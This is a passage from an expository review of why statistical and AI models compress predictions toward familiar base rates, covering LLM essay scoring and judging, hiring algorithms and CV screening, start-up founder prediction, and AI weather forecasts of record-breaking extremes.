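One proposed cause is hedging under uncertainty. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) found that when language models estimate quantities such as the length of a line, their answers lean towards the middle of the range, as people's do. A marker that is unsure of a grade also has good reason to choose the most common one. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used the open-weight model Gemma to sort 12,100 essays from TOEFL, a test of English, into low, medium and high bands. Gemma put 27.0% of the high essays in the medium band and rated 42.3% of the low ones too high. It placed 60.1% of all essays in the medium band, while human markers placed 54.3% there. That pattern fits hedging, but the study did not test the cause. A direct test would give a model more evidence about each student and check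 whether its marks spread out.

Training is another possible explanation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models trained on human preferences learn people's reluctance to give extreme ratings. Training on averaged scores could have a similar effect, because an average reaches the top of the scale only if every rater gives the top score. There is no direct evidence for either idea yet. Researchers would need to compare otherwise identical models trained on individual and averaged ratings.

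A third proposal is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the language model assigns to each. Software usually reports only the most likely score, which can hide differences between essays. If a model gives one essay a 90% chance of a 4 and a 10% chance of a 3, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, both get a 4. Their weighted averages are 3.9 and 4.4.

Researchers have tested this proposal, and it does not explain compression towards the middle. The version of Jev that reports the rounded average level had a slope of 0.29, compared with 0.37 for the version that reports the likeliest level. Both also gave lower scores than the human raters. Averaging is a form of shrinkage, since an essay with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4 gets 4.6 instead of 5. Reporting the likeliest score causes ties, which are a separate problem.

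Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the judges lacked the right reference class. The human raters had learned to apply the scale to essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. The judges had only the written descriptions of each level, which defined the top level as "native-like facility". For grammar, the levels differed mainly in words such as "many" and "some", which are hard to apply without knowing how many errors are normal. The judges matched the human grammar score on at most 19.0% of essays, compared with 50.4% for a human rater. They did much better on cohesion, where the descriptions name features that a reader can look for.

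This could explain the harshness better than the compression, but it is untested. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why Perplexity's Decider, another classifier given the same descriptions, matched the human scores almost as often as the raters matched each other.

### Scores that bunch near the top

When LLMs rate chatbot answers, their scores tend to bunch near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, one answer at a time. Some of the strongest models gave even the worse answers in these pairs an average score between 7 and 8 out of 10. The researchers' explanation is that most answers look good when a model sees them alone.

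This inflation raises the scores of weak answers and makes the best answers harder to identify. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B gave the better answer a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42.5%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to about 27%. GPT-4 had labeled the better answer in each pair, so the 50.1% measures agreement with another model, while the share of ties does not depend on those labels.

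### Remedies

Pairwise comparison avoids the scale. In *LCES*, Shibata and Miyamura (2025) asked models which of two essays was better and converted the answers into scores. These scores agreed with human marks better than those the models gave directly. Comparing every pair among 1,000 essays would take 499,500 judgments, so they trained a small ranking model on the comparisons to reduce the number needed. An examiner can use a ranking to find the best essay in a group, but still needs some human-marked essays to decide its grade.

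Using the probabilities behind a score takes less computation and recovers information lost when scores tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the probability-weighted average score picked the better of two answers more accurately than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's likeliest scores tied in 17% of pairs from one benchmark, and the averages chose correctly in 72% of those ties. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, also found that using the whole distribution usually works better.

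In Girrbach and colleagues' tests, the method raised Llama 3.3 70B's average accuracy from 76% to 80% but lowered Qwen3 14B's from 74% to 64%. A small classifier trained on Qwen's internal activations reached 78%, so the model held useful information that its stated probabilities did not reflect. Wang and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o to reason before scoring made its probabilities cluster more tightly around one score, which left less information for averaging to recover.

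Showing a model scored examples can reduce the compression of its scores toward the middle. In *MADRAG*, Keramati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a model an example essay for each possible score and had it mark each trait separately. Before it marked an essay, one AI agent argued for the essay's strengths and another for its weaknesses. Where at least one person had given the lowest or highest score, the share of the model's scores within a point of that extreme rose from 48% to 80% on the larger set of essays. Most of the improvement came from the examples and separate marking, which together reached 75% without the agents' arguments.

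A marker that gave everybody extreme scores would do well on essays chosen for their extreme human scores, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. But the system's agreement with human raters also improved across all the essays, so it was not simply giving more extreme scores.

Harshness is easier to correct, though each new version of a model needs its own correction. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, marks on the same ENEM essays fell by an average of 133 points. Recalibrating with 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of that shift on average. Asking the same model to mark an essay several times made its score more stable but no closer to the human marker's score.

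## Hiring algorithms and applicants with unusual records

The outcomes a hiring system learns from (the "labels") exist only for people somebody has already selected, so an employer can't use them to check its rejections. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An exam board can avoid it when checking an AI marker by asking a person to mark the same essays, including those the AI failed.

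Employers only see how the applicants they hire perform. They can discover that a system overrates a group because they hire some of its members, but if it underrates a group and they hire none of them, they get no new evidence and the low estimate never changes. For example, an applicant who changed careers at 45 may get a low prediction based on five earlier cases, and an employer who rejects her for it won't learn whether it was wrong.

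*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) describes two common training methods that make this worse. Developers either train the system to predict which applicants recruiters chose to interview, or count everyone without an interview as a failure. Either way, the system learns recruiters' past doubts as if they were facts about the applicants.

### Choosing whom to interview

Li and colleagues studied a large American company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers measured an applicant's quality by whether the firm would hire her if it interviewed her.

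The researchers first built an ordinary supervised learning model, which finds patterns in past cases with known outcomes and applies them to new cases. They trained it on the education, work history and demographic details of 2,617 people the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The model then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 later applicants, updating its predictions after every 100. It was only moderately accurate. Given one interviewee the firm had hired and one it had not, the model ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time.

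This model always chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. It could learn about a rare group only if some of its members happened to score well.

### A bonus for uncertainty

The researchers' second model began with the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants unlike those it had learned from:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B = √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

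Here x is a list of numbers describing the applicant, x̄ is the average of such lists, and V is a matrix recording how much each characteristic varied in the training data. B is large for someone who differs from the average in ways that are rare in the training data. The score is meant to be the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance, so the method is called an upper confidence bound.

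A simpler version shows how the rule works. Let B be the standard error of the success rate in the applicant's group, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the group's past success rate and n is the number of its members the firm has interviewed. Suppose one applicant comes from a well-known group with a success rate of 30%, and another from a rare group with a rate of 25%:

| Group | Past interviews | Predicted chance | Bonus | Score |
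|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 1,000 | 30% | 2.8 points | 32.8% |
| Rare | 20 | 25% | 19.0 points | 44.0% |
| Rare, after 20 more interviews and 9 hires | 40 | 35% | 14.8 points | 49.8% |
| Rare, after 20 more interviews and 3 hires | 40 | 20% | 12.4 points | 32.4% |

The ordinary model would choose the applicant from the well-known group for an interview. The model with the bonus would choose the one from the rare group, because the difference between the bonuses is larger than the 5-point difference between the predictions. If the rare group's success rate stayed at 25%, the model with the bonus would keep choosing applicants from that group until the firm had interviewed about 117 of them.

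The rate will probably change with the new interviews. If the firm hires 9 of the next 20, the prediction rises to 35%, and the rare group now deserves preference even without a bonus. If the firm hires only 3, the score drops just below that of the well-known group and the experiment ends. The firm will then have made about three fewer hires than the roughly six it would have made from 20 interviews with the well-known group. The ordinary model would have kept its estimate of 25% in both cases.

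The bonus leaves the applicant's predicted chance at 25%, and shrinkage may already have moved that figure towards the average. Unusual applicants of every quality receive the bonus, so it helps an exceptional one only by getting her an interview, where she can provide better evidence.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

To compare the models with the firm's recruiters, Li and colleagues used three methods to estimate how applicants would have done in interviews that never took place.

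The researchers first examined the applicants the firm had interviewed, whose outcomes they knew. Both models' scores predicted who got hired, but the scores of a third model, trained to imitate the recruiters' choices, did not. When the imitation model and the ordinary model disagreed, the firm had hired 5–8% of the people the imitation model favoured and 17–20% of those the ordinary model favoured.

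Next, the researchers used interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. If recruiters interview 5% of applicants with a certain kind of record, each one interviewed counts as 20. This method fails if recruiters see something important that is missing from the data, but these recruiters never met the applicants and worked from much the same information as the models.

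The firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, so the researchers could test whether recruiters had useful private insight. If they did, the applicants who got past a strict recruiter should have been better, but they were not. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their recruiter was lenient, those with high scores from either model were more likely to get the job.

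The second method gave these estimates for the whole pool of applicants:

| Who chose the interviewees | Share the firm would hire | Black or Hispanic interviewees | Female interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Both models did far better than the recruiters, so the firm could have interviewed more than twice as many Black and Hispanic applicants and still made more hires. Hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus reduced these applicants' share to 14% and made the model slightly less accurate.

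When the two models disagreed about people the firm had interviewed, those favoured by the model with the bonus were hired at least as often as those favoured by the ordinary model. This suggests that the ordinary model passed over some applicants who were as good as those it chose. The drop to 4.2% does not prove that it suppressed good applicants, because the people it chose to interview had the highest estimated hiring rate.

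The benefits of learning are less certain. Neither model visibly improved during the 16-month test, partly because the researchers could add outcomes only for people the firm had interviewed. They therefore ran a simulation in which Black applicants steadily improved until the firm would have hired all of them. The model with the bonus detected the improvement much sooner than the ordinary one. In simulations where a minority group's quality fell, it selected far fewer of that group. Such large changes favour a model that explores, but real groups of applicants rarely change so fast.

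The study also provides little evidence about exceptional people. Getting hired shows that an applicant met the firm's usual standard, not that she excelled. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had performance ratings.

### The employer's case for relying on base rates

Employers have good reasons to prefer applicants with familiar records. This firm received about 200 applications for each opening, and every interview took skilled employees away from other work. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a firm gains little from exploring when it already has plenty of data and the quality of applicants is stable. A small company that fills two posts a year would spend staff time on the experiment without interviewing enough unusual applicants to learn from it.

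Making exceptions by instinct has a poor record too. Li and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that firms made worse hires when managers overrode an algorithm's suggestions.

A mistaken hire also costs much more than a wasted interview. If a bad hire loses the firm as much money as a good hire makes it, the firm should hire only people more likely than not to succeed. If a bad hire loses three times as much, applicants should need a better than 75% chance of success. An applicant with a 40% chance may therefore deserve an interview but not yet a job. Li and colleagues applied their bonus only at the interview stage, and the firm still chose whom to hire through its usual process.

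Employers that interview thousands of people a year have the weakest case for caution, because they can test a doubtful estimate at little cost and will repeat the same mistake many times if they don't.

### Language models that screen CVs

Many employers now use a general-purpose language model to screen CVs without training it on their own hires. The model's assessments of unusual careers are based on its training text, so the employer may not know what evidence, if any, supports a low score.

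Career gaps seem to lower the scores that AI gives to CVs. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shatakshi Bhatnagar and other students at the University of Illinois wrote 20 job descriptions and five versions of a CV for each. The language model they tested gave lower scores to CVs with an unexplained gap of one or two years, while prestigious universities and employers made no significant difference. The experiment was small, but its result is consistent with a warning in *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (NYU Tandon School of Engineering, 2023) that gaps for maternity leave could cause models to screen out qualified people.

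When researchers asked them directly, however, all ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) leaned towards the view that people with employment gaps perform as well as others. The researchers knew of no published study that had established whether this is true. Without one, nobody can say what penalty for a gap, if any, the evidence would justify.

A missing track record may hurt an applicant more than a missing qualification. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) examined how a language model scored freelancers. The model gave the heaviest penalties for too little work experience and for no previous activity on the freelancing platform. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered a freelancer's score by only 0.06 points. If recruiters follow such scores, newcomers face the selective labels problem, because they need work on the platform to build the record that would get them work.

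Some rejections result from how a CV is worded rather than from the applicant's career. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested freely downloadable models on CVs that described the same competence in different ways. Even the models that were best at ranking stronger candidates higher reversed a large share of their decisions after a rewrite. Caution about unusual applicants cannot explain these reversals, because the applicant's reference class and the relevant evidence stayed the same. An employer could reduce this sensitivity to wording by scoring several rewrites of each CV and averaging the results.

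Employers can also exclude some information from the algorithm's assessment. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a system that matches skills and experience to a job without using dates or continuity of employment. The system cannot directly penalise a gap in an applicant's record, although the recruiter who reads its results still can.

It is hard to tell whether any of these systems reject the right people. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that auditors lack a large set of CVs that have a known correct ranking and were not in the models' training data.

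### Many employers using one model

One employer's mistake matters less if the next employer judges the applicant differently. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warned that this protection could disappear if many employers bought the same system.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. An excellent applicant who plays the games differently from current employees can therefore get a low score. Pymetrics also reused an applicant's results for 330 days, so a poor result carried over to her applications to other employers.

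On average, the models advised against 41.8% of applications, which usually meant rejection. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% failed at all four, compared with about 3% if every decision had been independent at that rate. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% failed at every one.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Repeated rejections were about as common as they would be if the firms had decided independently. This comparison is weaker evidence against shared systems than it seems, because the researchers had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would often be rejected everywhere even if every employer used its own method.

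Applying for more jobs made people less likely to be rejected from all of them. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of the models. But in a more realistic simulation, people had to apply for 25 jobs to reduce the risk of being rejected from every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

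Employers that buy models from different developers may still not get independent judgments. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models rate 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. The models tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, and the more accurate models made more similar errors. In a simulated market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

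The firms all had the same job description, so perfect judges would all have chosen the same quarter of applicants to interview and excluded the other 75%, which means that 20% is not a count of mistakes. The worrying result is that the models share errors, so an exceptional applicant whom one model underrates is likely to do badly with the others.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the best of those who remain, and so on. The same number of people find work as under independent rankings, though they may not be the same people. This objection is good where firms compete for a limited number of candidates. It is weaker where a system applies a fixed pass mark, as pymetrics did in this analysis, because a candidate below the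 mark stays below it however many others have found jobs.

Shared models also make selective labels worse. Suppose each of 20 employers has an independent 10% chance of hiring someone with an unusual career. There is an 88% chance that at least one will, and the result gives everyone some evidence about such people. If all 20 rely on one model's decision, the chance falls to 10%.

### Predicting which founders succeed

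Investors in start-ups deliberately look for rare successes, and researchers can follow the companies they turn down. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, collected anonymised profiles of 9,000 American founders, containing only information from before they started their companies. A founder counted as successful if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than that amount. The researchers included 810 successes, or 9%, although the real rate is about 1.9%. They then asked nine language models which founders would succeed. These four show the range of results:

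| Model | Share of its picks that succeeded | Share of successful founders it picked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% |

GPT-5 missed more than 95% of the successful founders, but this alone does not show suppression. Only 9% of the founders succeeded. At that base rate, few founders will look more likely than not to succeed, so an accurate judge that must answer yes or no should rarely say yes. Gemini found far more of the successes by picking about 4,400 of the 9,000 founders, but nearly 3,900 of its picks failed.

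Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o's picks succeeded at 3.2 times the base rate, compared with 2.9 times for leading venture capital firms. They caution that this comparison is unreliable because the success rate in their data is higher. If GPT-4o kept the same rates of hits and false alarms in a population where only 1.9% of founders succeed, about 7% of its picks would succeed, compared with 5.6% for the leading firms. But those firms can choose only among the deals open to them, so this difference doesn't show that the model is the better judge.

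In *When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026), the best model after more than 120 experiments missed 332 of the 405 successful founders in the final test. Most of those it missed probably looked ordinary on the available evidence. In a test sample, 84% of the successful founders had never sold a company or taken one public. Founders without such a record succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those who had done it once and 60% for those who had done it twice. Adding details that a language model had extracted from the written profiles did not help, because the profiles came from the same career data.

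Ihlamur concludes that the data contain too little information to do better. This is slightly overstated, because two other systems had scored higher on the benchmark's main measure, which combines the two percentages in the table and gives more weight to the first. Those systems evidently used some evidence that Ihlamur's model missed. But the profiles do omit the business idea, the rest of the team and the state of the market, and an investor can ask about all three before turning a founder down.

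## AI weather models and record-breaking events

Researchers can check weather forecasts against what happened, because instruments record the weather whether or not anyone predicted it. Employers, by contrast, seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Researchers can also compare AI weather models with strong physics-based models that forecast the same days from nearly the same information.

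A physics-based model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves equations for how air, heat and moisture move. A learned model instead of these equations uses a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather, usually from ERA5, a reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere several hours ahead, and repeating that step produces a forecast for days ahead. Learned models now match or beat the best physics-based ones on most average scores, with a fraction of the computation. But they learn only from past weather, and a record-breaking event is outside the range of what has happened before at that place.

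### A test on 249,000 records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The learned models were Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, and FuXi, from a team in Shanghai. The researchers divided all land outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. Any value beyond those limits in the test years counted as a record, so an unusually warm January day could be a heat record.

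The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells.

Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES beat all three at nearly every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar.

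The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, as if softly capped near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models also predicted fewer records than occurred and tended to miss the same ones, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

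### Guarding against hindsight

Even ideal forecasts look not extreme enough when they are judged only on days chosen for their extreme outcomes, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A list of missed records would therefore prove little, so Zhang and colleagues also reported errors over all days, which would have shown whether a model exaggerated everything. HRES's overall errors were similar in size to those of the AI models.

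The researchers also measured precision, the share of predicted records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that a model predicted. Predicting records everywhere raises recall but lowers precision. They therefore shifted each model's forecasts up and down in steps and compared precision at the same level of recall. HRES had higher precision for every type of record. This is a demanding test, because a model whose only fault was making forecasts that were too moderate could have matched HRES once its forecasts were shifted upwards.

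Finally, they selected cases by forecast instead of outcome, using the occasions when both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for daily operations predicted a record, whether or not one followed. HRES was still more accurate, though this comparison had far fewer cases.

These checks count false alarms as well as misses, which makes the study much stronger evidence of suppression than a collection of failures would be. The AI models also did not lack information. Those that started from ERA5 had a slight advantage, because ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after a forecast's starting time, compared with three hours for HRES. The study is weaker in how it defined ground truth.

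### Two versions of the truth

Most grid cells have no thermometer, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and scoring HRES against its own starting analysis, which is ECMWF's estimate of the weather when a forecast begins. But they had chosen the records from ERA5, and choosing a dataset's most extreme values favors those that its errors have exaggerated. Some of the records were therefore partly errors, which lowered only the AI models' scores.

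Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored every model against the same reference. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for forecasts two days ahead, on records selected from ERA5:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES's analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
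| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

Which model does better on record heat and cold depends on the choice of reference. For wind records that occurred, HRES does better with either reference, though not always for wind records that both models had predicted.

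Each reference favours the models that started from it, so neither column for heat is a neutral test. Zhang and colleagues partly anticipated this problem by also running GraphCast and Pangu-Weather from HRES's starting analysis and scoring everything against that analysis. HRES still did better on the records, so the choice of reference explains some of its lead, but probably not all.

### Why an average looks too timid

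Developers trained these three AI models to predict a single number with the smallest average error. For squared error, the best prediction is the average of all outcomes consistent with the evidence, which is a form of shrinkage.

Suppose the evidence supports a temperature of 39 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, following a bell curve, and the local record is 40 °C. The ideal single forecast is 39 °C. Days hotter than 40 °C average 41.3 °C, so the forecast is too low by an average of 2.3 °C on those days. The average shortfall is 3.9 °C on days hotter than 42 °C and 5.6 °C on days hotter than 44 °C. The error grows almost linearly with the threshold, even though the forecast is ideal and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that, in general, an ideal average falls short on outcomes selected for being extreme, and that raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall. Real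 data mix many kinds of weather, so the pattern may be less regular, but the growing error that Zhang and colleagues found is not enough to conclude that the models cannot extrapolate (predict values beyond the range of their training data).

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tested whether the same models' forecasts contained useful information about extremes. They converted each single forecast into a set of probabilities, using the outcomes that had followed the model's higher and lower forecasts. They scored the probabilities beyond a high threshold on every day, including days without an extreme. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds. Much of the underestimation therefore looks like scale compression, which a user could correct.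 But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same data they scored, so they measured the models' potential without demonstrating a working correction.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) adds that HRES is a single simulation of what might happen, so comparing it with an average is unfair. In the paper's data, HRES was warmer than the average of ECMWF's other simulations on more than 80% of heat records. This argument is incomplete, because an ordinary member of a well-calibrated set of simulations would be warmer than the average only about half the time, whether or not a record followed. Something else must have made HRES warmer on those days, perhaps its finer resolution.

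### Newer models that give probabilities

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of dozens of different forecasts for the same day. If 6 of 60 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 10%. Users no longer have to choose between an average that understates extremes and a single speculative forecast of a record.

Wessel and colleagues compared two of Google's ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat records in 2022. They also corrected ECMWF's ensemble statistically, as weather services often do. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

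| Ensemble | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Actual records for every 100 expected | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 39–45% | 148 | – |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% |

The first column of figures covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead, and the others cover forecasts three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 missed few records and was well calibrated, so on this evidence it did not suppress heat records. The corrected ECMWF ensemble missed as few, but only because it gave records too much probability overall.

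The study covers one variable in one year, and its results again depend on the reference data. The two AI ensembles no longer clearly beat ECMWF's when scored against ERA5. They did better than ECMWF's when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, improving the Brier score for records by 7–19%. But about half of the stations' records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's.

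Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 records for heat, cold and wind, using a score that combines the chance of a record with its size. All four beat ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold at the record threshold when scored against ERA5. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in heat forecasts two days ahead came from days without a record, when it gave less probability to records that didn't occur. This made its forecasts more accurate, but it doesn't mean the model predicted the actual records any better.

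The cold records are better evidence that the newer models can go beyond past extremes. For those that broke the old limit by more than two standard deviations of the usual yearly variation, all four AI ensembles did better than ECMWF's, and WeatherNext 2's error was roughly half as large as ECMWF's. There were only 203 such cases, many probably from the same cold spells. The AI ensembles did less well on wind. One, a small version of GenCast, did worse than ECMWF's throughout, and two others lost their lead on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

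AI models show a similar weakness in forecasting tropical cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. Yet both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds in forecasts a few days ahead. ERA5 also underestimates cyclone winds, and the models' predicted wind strengths stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on ECMWF's newer analyses. The models may therefore have learned the error from their training data.

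*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 published studies, concludes that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. The review left out studies not yet published in journals, and nearly all the tests of records it covers used AI models that give a single forecast. Its conclusion is therefore sound for those older models, but it offers little evidence about the newer AI ensembles.

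### Removing strong storms from the training data

Comparing different models can't show why one of them fails. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, FourCastNet, on different selections of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They trained one version on all the data. For another, they removed every sample with a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above on the five-step hurricane scale, which took out a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept all the strong storms.

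The researchers then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023. The full version and the control forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, but the version trained without strong storms did not. Its forecast central pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, while a Category 5 storm in ERA5 is below 970 hPa (lower pressure means a stronger storm). When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

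This is clear evidence of suppression. All three versions had the same design and the same information about each storm, so that information supported a much stronger forecast than the restricted version gave. Average scores would not have revealed the fault, because the versions were about equally good at forecasting ordinary weather and weaker cyclones.

The researchers also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean at a time. A model trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast some of them, apparently by learning from Pacific storms, and the reverse was also true. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure did not help, because they develop differently. The useful reference class was therefore storms with the same physical mechanism, in any ocean.

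### The Dubai rainfall of 2024

On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded Dubai. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that the city's airport received 144 mm of rain in 24 hours, about as much as it usually gets in a year and a half. In ERA5, rainfall averaged over a square 100 km across reached 60 mm in 12 hours, whereas the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm.

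In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that GraphCast and ECMWF's learned model, AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm of rain five days ahead. FuXi got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event well.

The storm was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the Northern Hemisphere. The training data contained many storms of the same kind elsewhere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues argue that the models learned from those storms, a process they call translocation, and found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would test this explanation directly, but it required too much computation. One successful forecast also doesn't show how often these models predict floods that never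 come.

What a model learns from other events can improve one part of a forecast and worsen another. Messori and colleagues describe a cold front that crossed the American High Plains in December 2022 and lowered temperatures by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted its arrival better than physics-based models, which moved it too slowly, but the AI models did not reproduce the extreme temperature contrast. The scientists who studied the front suspect that the AI models had learned how fast fronts usually move. If so, relying on the base rate improved the forecast's timing but obscured the front's unusual temperature contrast.

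### Causes and remedies

Training on squared error explains much of why the single forecasts understate extremes, and training a model to give probabilities largely removes this bias. A lack of training examples caused the failure in the FourCastNet experiment. But it cannot fully explain why HRES beat the operational version of GraphCast on the records of 2020, because GraphCast's developers had trained that version further on data from 2016 to 2021, which included those records.

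Zhang and colleagues also blame the absence of physical laws, but the FourCastNet experiment gives this explanation little support. The model trained on all the data violated the balance between wind and pressure found in real cyclones about as badly as the model trained without strong storms. Only the model trained without strong storms failed to predict Category 5 storms, so enforcing this balance might not have helped.

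Giving rare events more weight in training can help only if the data contain some. For unprecedented events, training on simulated extremes is more promising. Physics-based models can generate storms stronger than any on record, and the FourCastNet results suggest that a learned model would benefit from such examples. Messori and colleagues report that this approach remains largely untested for record-breaking events.

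A learned model may also be able to generate extremes itself. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a model trained without the 96 most extreme storm samples, including Hurricane Harvey. It still generated storms more extreme than any in its training data. However, StormGen was instructed to produce an extreme storm, while a forecaster must also work out when one is coming.

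Combining AI and physics-based models already works well. Messori and colleagues found that learned corrections to physics-based forecasts improved predictions of many kinds of extremes. For the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed large-scale forecasts from the AI model Pangu-Weather into a regional physics-based model, which extended useful warnings of 400 mm of rain from 3 to 8.5 days ahead.

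The best model for a warning service also depends on the costs of missed events and false alarms. In a comparison that Messori and colleagues cite, HRES correctly forecast more extremes and was more valuable where protection was cheap compared with the damage, while AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection was expensive.

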